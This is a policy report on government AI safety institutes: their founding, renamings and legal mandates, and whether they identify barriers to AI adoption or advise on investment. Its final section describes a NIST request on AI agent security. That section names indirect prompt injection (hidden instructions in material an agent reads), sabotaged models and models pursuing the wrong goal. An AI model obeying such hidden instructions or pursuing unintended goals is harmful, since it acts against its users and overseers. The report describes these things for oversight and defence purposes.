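# Government AI Safety Institutes and Their Advice on Investment and Barriers to Responsible AI Adoption

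## What a government AI safety institute is

A government AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems, develops better tests and advises government on the results. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The institutes mostly study frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Their main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Some have since dropped "safety" from their names, but bodies of this kind are still called AI safety institutes.

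Ministers have defended these institutes on security and economic grounds. The security argument is that a government should know early if a new model could help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. The economic argument is roughly that people and firms will use AI more readily once somebody credible has checked it. This second argument could give an institute a part in decisions about what to fund and buy, although its founders set it up for testing.

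### Origins in November 2023

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce of April 2023, which the government presented as a way to help the country "build and adopt" safe AI. In September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to the House of Lords. The government launched the institute on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. This put the taskforce "on a permanent footing", in the words of the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

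Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that only the taskforce's safety research and evaluations moved to the new body. Other teams in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the work of finding new public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities. The institute therefore began without responsibility for promoting the use of AI.

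The department set out its reasons for creating the institute in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In the foreword, Michelle Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", and the institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances. The more practical argument was that AI companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced systems themselves, to no common standard, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests also required secret knowledge about weapons or national security that only a government holds. The department expected safer AI to "pave the way for increased adoption", but it gave the institute no separate task for adoption.

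Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute while visiting Britain during the same summit. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would turn the existing AI Risk Management Framework into usable guidelines, tools and benchmarks. The framework came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, which also became the institute's host. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), said the institute would support the department's duties under the order, including standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content. The institute's origin in a standards agency still distinguishes its work from that of the British institute,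 which grew out of a research taskforce.

### Three functions and ten bodies

Araujo, Fort and Guest grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that worked on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. They identified three core functions for these institutes.

- **Research** covers methods for testing AI, basic work on making it safer, and efforts to build up the field.
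- **Standards** covers guidelines and protocols. Outside the EU these are mostly voluntary standards, agreed technical practices that organisations may follow but are not legally bound to follow.
- **Cooperation** means acting as a bridge between governments, companies and the public, at home and abroad.

To evaluate a model, an institute needs research to design a good test, standards so that others run the test the same way, and cooperation to get access to the model.

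Advising on investment is not among the three functions, but it could arise as a by-product, since a test that exposes a weakness implies that somebody should pay to fix it. Araujo and colleagues recorded two criticisms that bear on how good such advice would be. Some analysts thought the institutes were too specialised and neglected matters such as national competitiveness and innovation. A team that knows frontier risks well may have little basis for telling a hospital or a small manufacturer what to buy. Others worried that closeness to industry might affect impartiality, and that worry grows if the advice could move money towards or away from the companies whose models the institute needs to access.

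The table lists the main bodies. "Power to compel" means legal power to make a company hand over a model, provide information or change its conduct.

| Jurisdiction | Current name | Host | Founded | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | 2023 | No |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | NIST, Department of Commerce | 2023 | No |
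| EU | European AI Office | European Commission | 2024 | Yes, under the EU AI Act |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | 2024 | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 2024 | No |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | 2024 (centre set up in 2022) | No |
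| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | 2024 | No |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | 2025 | No |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | IndiaAI Mission, Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 2025 | No |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced 2025 | No |

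The EU AI Office is a regulator that also does an institute's work, but the other institutes depend on companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale, but they also say its access to those models depends on the companies' goodwill and is under threat.

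An order by President Trump asks but does not require companies to show the government powerful new models before their public release, as CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

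### New names and a new ministry

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In his statement, published in the UK Parliament's record as *AI Security Institute* (2025), he linked the change to national security and crime. He said the institute would concentrate on matters such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. Kyle also said that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias.

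That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which the department listed societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as one of four areas for early evaluations. The rename looks more like a narrowing than a clarification. Kyle also said that work on responsible adoption belonged to the department's assurance programme. Responsible adoption means using AI with its risks identified, reduced and monitored to a standard the user can justify. In assurance, a party other than the developer checks a system and gives buyers and the public evidence that it meets stated requirements.

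The American change, in June 2025, came with a sharper break in tone. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the US centre industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It also gave the centre the job of assessing foreign AI systems and their adoption, and of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. (For a time the centre shared the initials CAISI with the Canadian institute, a steady source of confusion.)

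Carvao (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, read the renaming as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. That seems right as an account of the stated purpose, but the testing work changed less. Lutnick kept the centre inside NIST, kept agreements with developers voluntary, and kept cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to examine. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues had speculated that a second wave of institutes, perhaps starting in France, might be more interested in innovation. The US institute, a founding member of the first wave, later turned that way too.

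By November 2026 the US centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The description on NIST's page for the renamed centre opens almost word for word as Lutnick's did, with "commercial AI systems" changed to "commercial SI systems". Perhaps more important than the wording, officials at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story on PBS News. The version on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. This makes it hard for outsiders to trace the effect of its findings.

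In July 2026 the UK government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and redistributed its functions. It moved AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute's page on the government website confirms its move. Separate teams had handled testing and public-sector adoption in the old department. The move brought both closer to the Prime Minister but did not make adoption part of the institute's job.

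### The international network

The institutes have had a common forum since 21 November 2024, when representatives of nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the members as technical organisations and covered "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. That wording allowed Australia, which had not yet announced an institute, to be a member. The other members are Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India is not a member.

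In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. In its press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also called public trust "vital to AI adoption", repeating the economic argument of 2023.

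The network has produced guidance rather than decisions. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it completed its first best-practice document, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The AI Security Institute explains in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the document is meant for third-party evaluators, the outside testers on whom assurance depends. INESIA, the French member, published a companion piece on what to do when money and time are short. It advised settling first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step.

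### From a finding to spending

Readers can also use INESIA's advice to judge whether an institute has influenced spending. There are four steps between a test and a payment.

1. **A finding.** The institute establishes something, for instance that a safeguard fails under attack. It may also learn from outsiders through a request for information, a public notice in which an agency asks for written evidence on set questions.
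2. **A recommendation.** Somebody concludes that money should go to a particular purpose. If the adviser puts that purpose ahead of others, it is an investment priority.
3. **A decision.** A person or body that holds a budget accepts the recommendation. In the US Congress this step has two parts: authorisation permits a programme and suggests a sum, and appropriation provides the money.
4. **Spending.** The money reaches a contractor, a laboratory or a public service.

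A finding can fail to lead to spending at any stage. It may lead to no recommendation, Congress may authorise a programme and never fund it, or a department may announce a sum and spend it late or on something else. Spending that follows advice may also have been planned already, so the timing alone does not show that the advice caused it.

The steps also work differently depending on the kind of money. For ordinary public spending, the institute advises and a minister or legislature decides. For public research grants, an institute may hold the budget itself. It can then take the first three steps alone, and its influence is easy to see. Private investment is the hardest case, because companies and investors decide for their own reasons and seldom publish them. An institute influences private investment indirectly, mainly by removing barriers to adoption. A barrier is anything that stops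 an organisation from using AI or delays it: cost, lack of skills, legal doubt or lack of trust.

A British example from October 2026 shows how much the public can usually see of the link between an institute's work and a government decision. The government extended a programme that uses frontier models for cyber defence, after two pilots had helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which the UK institute co-published, links the decision quite directly to these results, but it does not credit the institute with the pilots or give a sum for the extension.

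In the second episode, the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. The next day he read two passages of the letter to the Liaison Committee, the House of Commons committee that questions prime ministers. Byrne (2026), an MP who took part, gives the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the passages, the institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. The institute presented both points as findings and did not request money in either passage.

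Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI the same day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also pointed to £500 million from the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It listed that money as already settled, so a day-old letter can hardly have led to it, though earlier advice from the institute may have helped. Burnham told the committee that his intervention had come from the institute, talks with the AI companies and conversations with other leaders.

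## What founding documents, laws and bills tell the institutes to do

No text that sets up or governs an AI safety institute appears to expressly require it to recommend investment priorities. Only a few require an institute to look for barriers, and those few concern different kinds of barrier. Lawmakers and ministers usually give such duties instead to a White House office, Congress's auditor, a presidential committee or a separate centre for adoption.

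The texts differ on whether the body must identify barriers, what those barriers hinder, whether the body may recommend spending, and who receives its reports. In the American bills, "shall" creates a duty, while "may" gives an official a power that can go unused.

### Three meanings of "barrier"

The ordinary kind of barrier is a barrier to using AI. For example, a hospital may put off buying a diagnostic tool because it cannot judge the tool's quality. Policy texts also mention barriers to adopting voluntary standards, which can affect even a company that uses AI all day. A developer may skip the government's testing guideline because it takes weeks to follow and no customer asks about it. A regulatory barrier to innovation is a rule that stops a firm from building or selling something, or makes it slow and expensive to do so.

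The same law can create a regulatory barrier and remove a barrier to use. If it makes the toolmaker pay for an outside test, the toolmaker faces a new requirement, but the hospital no longer has to judge the tool by itself. An official looking for regulatory barriers will mostly recommend repealing or amending rules, which needs little public money. Removing barriers to use more often requires spending on training, computers or technical staff. The meaning of "barrier" in a mandate therefore determines much of the advice that can result.

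### Executive texts in Britain and the United States

In the British institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told it to carry out evaluations, do basic safety research and exchange information. These functions do not include finding out why organisations do not use AI, or advising on spending. The department also said the institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for a company's decision to release a model.

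Two smaller passages come closer to advice on investment and adoption. The department suggested that the institute might help collect and share data on how people deploy and use AI, to assess its effects on society. Such data would also show where people are not using AI, although the department did not draw that connection. It also placed the secretariat for an international report on the science of AI safety in the institute, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Bengio's group had to "identify areas of research priority" but make no policy or regulatory recommendations. A list of research priorities is close to a list of investment priorities, but it can be written without working out who will pay.

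The US institute's strategic vision of May 2024 made the economic case for safety more openly, but the obstacles it listed were gaps in the institute's own science, such as the lack of agreed measurements and mature testing methods. On this view, the institute would help adoption by doing its ordinary work well, and would not need to ask businesses what was holding them back.

The U.S. Department of Commerce listed six tasks for the institute when Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Only the task on foreign regulation concerns a barrier of any kind, and none deals with adoption by American organisations. Carvao (2025) wrote the next day that Lutnick's language was "somewhat contradictory", because the centre would hold AI to national security standards, yet those standards would no longer limit innovators.

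A month later, the White House argued in its AI Action Plan (archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan*) that slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, had replaced the supply of models and tools as the bottleneck. The administration blamed distrust and poor understanding of the technology, a complicated regulatory landscape, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk.

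The plan then divides the work among several bodies, and the US centre gets little of the part on barriers:

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the President's science office, would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI innovation and adoption.
- The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the President's budget, would work with all agencies to find and revise or repeal such rules.
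- NIST would lead efforts in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, bringing people together to speed up national standards and measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.
- The US centre would evaluate Chinese models for censorship and propaganda, help write guidance for agencies that run their own evaluations, and host meetings on evaluation at least twice a year.

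Advice on funding also falls to other offices. The science office leads a research and development plan to guide federal AI research investment, and the administration has already named some of its priorities, including interpretability (understanding why a model produces a given output). The US centre collaborates on an interpretability programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, but the plan gives it no say in how that subject ranks against others. The budget office would have agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funds, and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. A finding about a regulatory barrier could therefore affect funding quite quickly, but no safety institute takes part in this process.

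The centre's priorities had shifted by the following spring. In late March, NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for the centre to its outside advisory committee. The first was to support the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy", and the second was to shape the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI. The other three were tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

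The same slides contain the clearest statement that the centre should look for barriers to use. The centre and the White House science office would hear from people in healthcare, finance and education to develop a roadmap of evaluation projects to lower barriers. The centre would publish the other barriers "for other agencies to address".

That division makes sense for a testing body. The centre can build a test if a bank hesitates because it cannot tell how often a model leaks customer data, but somebody else has to act if the obstacle is an old supervisory rule. Publishing a problem is a weak way to pass it on, because no agency has to respond. The slide lists the centre's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, as the presenter of the five focus areas. They have no legal force, so a successor could present different ones.

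### What H.R. 9363 would write into law

The US centre has never had a statute of its own. H.R. 9363, a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give it one, and it contains the most specific duty on barriers in any of the American bills. The version that matters is the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft of 22 June that replaces the bill's entire earlier text. It would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. (That would be a fourth name for the same body, and a clerical clause at the end of the draft still uses the second.)

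Under the bill, the centre's director "shall" help NIST's laboratories to develop standards, guidelines and best practices for testing, security and reliability, and to encourage their voluntary adoption. The director may add other subjects. The director must then assess whether "covered entities" are adopting these practices, and "any barrier to such voluntary adoption".

The definitions narrow this duty considerably. A covered entity is one with "a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate" a covered AI system, and a covered system is one whose capabilities matter for national or economic security. The centre would publish the exact definition within 180 days of enactment. The duty therefore concerns barriers to adopting standards among companies that in many cases sell AI to others. It would apply if a leading developer ignored a guideline on data-centre security, but not if a hospital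 could not afford an AI diagnostic tool or a small manufacturer's staff did not trust AI tools.

It is also unclear where the assessment would go. The commerce secretary would have to report every year to the science committee in the House and the commerce committee in the Senate, within 90 days of the President's budget. The report must cover:

- the centre's own budget, goals, priorities and measures of performance;
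- its consultations with other agencies;
- the state of international competition in AI;
- gaps in the centre's staffing;
- new capabilities that may affect national or economic security.

That list omits barriers to the adoption of standards. A separate clause permits the director to publish evaluations of AI systems, but it does not cover the work on barriers. A director could therefore comply with the bill by completing the assessment of barriers without sharing it. Congress would probably ask for it, but the drafters could have settled the matter by adding barriers to the list.

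The director does get one good route for advice. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director "may submit assessments and recommendations directly" to the National Security Council and the science office, provided the recommendations fall within the centre's duties. If the director found that small developers skip a security guideline because the tests cost too much, the text would allow a recommendation that the government pay for a shared testing facility. The director would not be required to make recommendations, though, and neither recipient appropriates money. The route is still considerably more direct than that of an ordinary NIST office, which would have to send its views up through the Commerce Department.

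Only one provision explicitly mentions recommendations about funding. Under it, the commerce secretary may study whether the centre should move elsewhere in the department or become an agency in its own right. The study would include recommendations to Congress on the centre's authority and on "amounts of funding for the Center". The study is optional, the centre's director would not write it, and the funding recommendations would cover the centre's own budget rather than where the country should invest in AI.

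The director would have no power to regulate, make rules or enforce them. Companies would sign testing agreements voluntarily, and no government body could use the information a company shared to regulate the activity it described. The centre could not publish that information without the company's consent. These protections should encourage companies to be frank about why they ignore a guideline, but they also mean that the best evidence on barriers may never become public. The whole section would expire after five years.

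The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte offered two amendments and withdrew both. The first would have raised the authorised funding, which he called "insufficient" for so many responsibilities. The second would have removed a cap of 15 on the technical experts the centre could hire outside the normal civil service rules. He said the right figures were not yet clear. Neither amendment would have changed the duty on barriers.

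### Who looks for barriers in the other bills

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), a U.S. Senate bill from four senators of both parties led by Todd Young of Indiana, would also establish the centre by law. It lists 17 functions, ranging from tests for synthetic images to a toolkit for recovering from cyber incidents, but none is to identify barriers to adoption. The centre would hold meetings twice a year to speed up the adoption of national standards in sectors such as biotechnology, agriculture and healthcare, but it would not have to find out why a sector was slow to adopt them.

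The senators give the search for obstacles to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Within a year of enactment, the auditor would report on "regulatory impediments to innovation", with examples of federal laws that affect innovation and of infrastructure and energy rules that unduly burden AI. The auditor would also evaluate how far the government had adopted AI, and could recommend legislation or administrative action. The report would have to take account of the effect of voluntary standards that the government helped to develop. It could therefore list the centre's own products as obstacles, which is a good reason for someone outside the centre to write it.

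S. 3952 would also expressly require the director of the White House science office, not the centre, to draw up "a list of priorities for Federal investment" in public government data for training and evaluating AI systems. The centre's nearest equivalent function would be to compile a list of high-priority occupations for training, in consultation with the labour secretary. The bill does not attach any training money to that list, though colleges and agencies might well use it to decide where to direct such money.

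The bill would also have NIST and the Department of Energy run a programme of testbeds, where developers and users can try out AI systems under controlled conditions. Within three years, they would have to evaluate whether the programme had increased the "integration and use" of AI by public bodies and companies, and report to Congress. This comes close to measuring responsible adoption, and few other provisions in these bills require anyone to check whether testing leads to use. However, NIST and the Department would be evaluating their own programme, so they might overstate its success.

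The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft released in June 2026 by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, goes furthest in combining adoption with safety. The centre's purpose would partly be to "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI systems. It would advise the commerce secretary, the President and other agencies on the safety and security of advanced AI. It would also license private auditors of frontier developers and use patterns in their findings to recommend legislation, regulation or administrative action. The draft again assigns the search for regulatory obstacles to Congress's auditor, in a section with the same heading as the Senate's.

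The annual report to Congress is the part of the draft closest to broad economic advice. In it, the centre would assess trends in computing infrastructure, energy, semiconductor supply chains and the workforce, along with any "strategic bottlenecks" that might call for legislation or regulation, "including deregulation". It would also compare adoption rates and infrastructure investment in the United States and competitor countries. Reporting a shortage of transformers or trained electricians would, in effect, be recommending investment.

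But the reporting clause covers bottlenecks that the centre has identified under a particular paragraph of its duties, and that paragraph is about red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and building testbeds with allies. It doesn't mention energy, chips or bottlenecks, so the draft would have the centre report on bottlenecks without telling it to look for them. The clause looks like a remnant of an earlier version in which the paragraph had other contents.

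### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of this is in force, and Congress has little time left to pass it. H.R. 9363 cleared its committee in June, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. S. 3952 went to the Senate commerce committee when it was introduced in February. The Great American draft, which would suspend many state AI laws for three years, met opposition on other grounds. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

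Bills that have not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will take over the majority that month. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported that the technology coalition Chamber of Progress hoped for more attention to consumer protection and access to AI's benefits. The centre still exists by executive decision, so officials could rename it in November without asking Congress.

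On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three newer proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act released by three House members. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) had described the July version of Trahan's bill as a possible first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. Under all three proposals, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside the companies. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

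These proposals would change the centre's position more than H.R. 9363 would. Obernolte's bill keeps a tester that depends on companies' consent. A regulator in the same department, with its own evaluations and the power to stop a release, would either need the centre as its laboratory or take over the centre's most important work. The shared structure that Hashim and colleagues describe concerns the control of dangerous models and has no evident place for advice on adoption. If one of the three passes, the centre could easily end up paying little attention to why hospitals and banks hesitate to adopt AI.

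### Asia, Europe and Australia

South Korea has gone further than most countries in putting its institute into law. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute. The institute's work includes analysing risks, researching safety policy, developing evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries. Under Article 8, a national committee under the President, rather than the institute, deliberates on AI investment strategy and on finding and improving regulations that hold the industry back.

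The main purpose of Japan's 2025 AI law is to promote AI. A headquarters of cabinet ministers, led by the Prime Minister, drafts a basic plan for AI research, development and use. The first plan, which the government adopted in December 2025, includes strengthening the Japanese institute as a centre for evaluation. The institute can contribute technical findings to later plans, but the ministers choose the priorities.

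India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025, which are not legislation, propose an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, advised by a committee of experts. The IndiaAI Safety Institute would do research, test systems, draft standards and provide technical guidance. Its findings would therefore go through the group before any funding decision, and the expert committee is a more natural source of strategic advice than the institute.

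The European Commission's decision of January 2024 creating the AI Office gave the office a part in enforcing the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as well as the task of supporting the development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI. Because the office is part of the Commission, it is also close to the officials who run European funding programmes. This gives it better access to spending decisions than a separate institute would have, but does not oblige it to rank investments.

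Australia's government split safety and adoption between two bodies in the same department. The AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025, monitors and tests advanced systems, and advises ministers and regulators on risks and on where the law may need to change. The National AI Centre leads on adoption and publishes guidance for businesses. For example, the centre would deal with a manufacturer's lack of AI skills, while the institute would deal with a new model that can help criminals forge identity documents.

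The table sets out the answers to the four questions. "No provision" means that the functions in the text do not include it.

| Text | Must the institute identify barriers? | Barriers to what? | May it recommend spending? | Who receives its reports or advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK founding paper, 2023 | No | None named | No provision | Policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public |
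| US strategic vision, 2024 | No | Gaps in safety science only | No provision | NIST and the Commerce Department |
| US renaming statement, 2025 | Only abroad | Foreign regulation of American technology | No provision | Commerce Department and other agencies |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | No, White House offices do | Regulatory barriers to innovation and adoption | No, the science office guides research investment | Federal agencies |
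| US centre's focus areas, 2026 | Yes, as an aim without legal force | Using AI | No provision | Other agencies, through publication |
| H.R. 9363 substitute, 2026 | Yes | Adopting voluntary standards | Not expressly, but it may make recommendations within its duties | National Security Council and White House science office; the secretary reports to Congress |
| S. 3952, 2026 | No, Congress's auditor does | Regulatory barriers to innovation | No, the science office lists priorities for public data | Congress, on the work of a consortium of outside experts |
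| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Partly, through "strategic bottlenecks" | Computing, energy, chips and workforce | Not expressly | Commerce secretary, President, Congress and agencies |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No, the national committee does | Regulatory barriers to industry | No, the committee considers investment strategy | Science ministry |
| Japan, AI law and basic plan | No | None assigned to the institute | No, ministers set the plan | Government ministries |
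| India, governance guidelines | No | None assigned to the institute | No provision | AI Governance Group |
| EU, decision creating the AI Office | Not expressly | None named | Not expressly | European Commission |
| Australia, institute's announced role | No, the National AI Centre leads on adoption | Using AI | No provision | Ministers and regulators |

### Should one body promote AI and judge its safety?

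The Australian split reflects an old worry about public bodies with competing goals. An institute with a goal for adoption has a reason to play down a test result that would frighten buyers. It could do this without falsifying anything, because staff choose which models to test first, how hard to attack them and how to word the summary, and a preference for adoption can influence each choice.

Congress has separated the promotion of an industry from its regulation before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate commission. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, Congress removed the promotion of civil aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties. The comparison with AI safety institutes is loose, because both agencies could shut down an operator and most institutes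 cannot compel anyone. But an institute without such powers depends mostly on its credibility, so suspicion of bias may harm it more.

The reply is that testing and standards serve both aims. A buyer who cannot tell a secure model from an insecure one may buy neither. A bad test result also helps, because the buyer can choose a better product and the developer has a reason to fix the weak one. The White House lists the lack of clear risk standards among the causes of slow adoption, which supports this argument. After the American institute was renamed, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* included a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

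The reply works well for measurement. If the centre reports how often an attack succeeds and leaves the decision to the buyer, a wish to see more AI in use does no obvious harm. The reply is weaker when the centre has an interest in whose AI is adopted. In March, NIST told its advisers that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones to the centre's automated attacks. In the same presentation, it listed support for the adoption of American AI abroad as one of the centre's aims. The finding may be right, but a buyer in a third country would have reason to discount it. The best remedy available is to release the test code so that sceptical buyers can rerun the tests, which NIST had done for some related tests.

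The conflict between promoting AI and overseeing its safety is sharpest in the Great American draft. The centre would speed up adoption and refer cases to the Attorney General for enforcement, and it could charge the largest developers fees to cover its costs. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines acceptable protection against catastrophe as enough to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. A generous estimate of the benefits would therefore lower the safety requirement, and the body overseeing that judgement would itself have been founded partly to promote AI.

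But separation also has a drawback, because it divides relevant information between two bodies. In Australia, the National AI Centre hears from businesses that distrust AI, while the institute has the evidence on whether their distrust is justified. A small firm that refuses to let an AI agent handle its payments may be timid, or it may understand the security problem better than its competitors do. The two bodies have to share information to know whether public money should go into persuading that firm or fixing the agent.

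## What organisations say stops them adopting AI

Businesses that do not use AI mostly tell official statisticians that they have no use for it or lack the skills. Organisations that respond to the US centre's consultations talk far more about security, testing and monitoring. Both groups may be describing their own situations accurately. The centre hears largely from firms that already build, sell or run AI systems, while a statistical agency also surveys businesses such as bakeries and haulage firms. Whom an institute asks matters a good deal, because the two sets of answers support different uses of public money.

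### The listening sessions of 2026

On 17 February 2026 the centre invited organisations in healthcare, financial services and education to virtual workshops on what hinders and helps AI adoption in their sectors. In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*, it asked for examples of AI projects that had succeeded or failed, and the circumstances that made the difference. This is more useful than asking only for complaints, because comparing a hospital where a tool failed with one where the same tool succeeded can show which obstacle mattered.

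To apply, an organisation had to email its contact details, name its sector and describe its current barriers in no more than one page. The description had to address one or more common uses of AI, such as fraud alerts at a bank, rather than AI in general. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, shared the invitation with people who follow technical standards in *Help Shape AI Adoption in Healthcare, Finance, and Education* (2026). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that NIST extended the original 20 March deadline to 31 March with four days to go. A late extension can mean that few have applied, though agencies extend deadlines for other reasons too.

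The centre chose the participants from those who applied. NIST warned that places were limited and that it might have to turn some applicants away. It aimed for "a reasonable range of domain stakeholders" and especially encouraged specialists in buying, evaluating and integrating AI systems to apply. The announcement set no quota for small or rural organisations, or for organisations that had decided against AI.

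NIST scheduled the workshops for April, but staff were still reviewing the submissions on 9 April, when it last updated the announcement. Stevie Bergman, the centre's head of applied systems, discussed its work with these sectors at a Washington conference on 6 May. According to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, Bergman said buyers needed help to work out "which should I adopt, which is best for my use cases". Experts in each field tell NIST what they need to know before they can trust a system, and NIST can then run pilots and publish papers and guidelines.

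No such paper from the sessions appears to have come out by early December 2026, and NIST does not seem to have released the one-page submissions or a list of participants or barriers. The other agencies that the centre expected to deal with some of these barriers still have no published account of them to work from. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which makes an early release look less likely.

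### The request for information on AI agents

The centre had already asked the public a narrower question on 8 January, when it published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), with responses due by 9 March. An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it use tools and act, for instance by sending emails or changing records. The centre limited the request to agents whose actions have lasting effects outside the agent, and to security problems that come from the model rather than from ordinary software faults. The main example is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The other examples are deliberately sabotaged models and models that do harm without any attacker because they pursue the wrong goal.

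The centre's question on adoption, 1(c), was how far security threats create barriers to wider use of agents. The centre told respondents with little time to concentrate on nine other questions, including 2(e), which partly covers what stops organisations from following cybersecurity guidelines. It seems to have cared more about barriers to adopting standards than about barriers to adopting AI.

In 5(c) of the request, the centre also came close to asking about investment priorities. It asked where future research should go "to unlock the benefits of adoption" and which approaches deserve priority, but not what the research would cost or who should pay for it.

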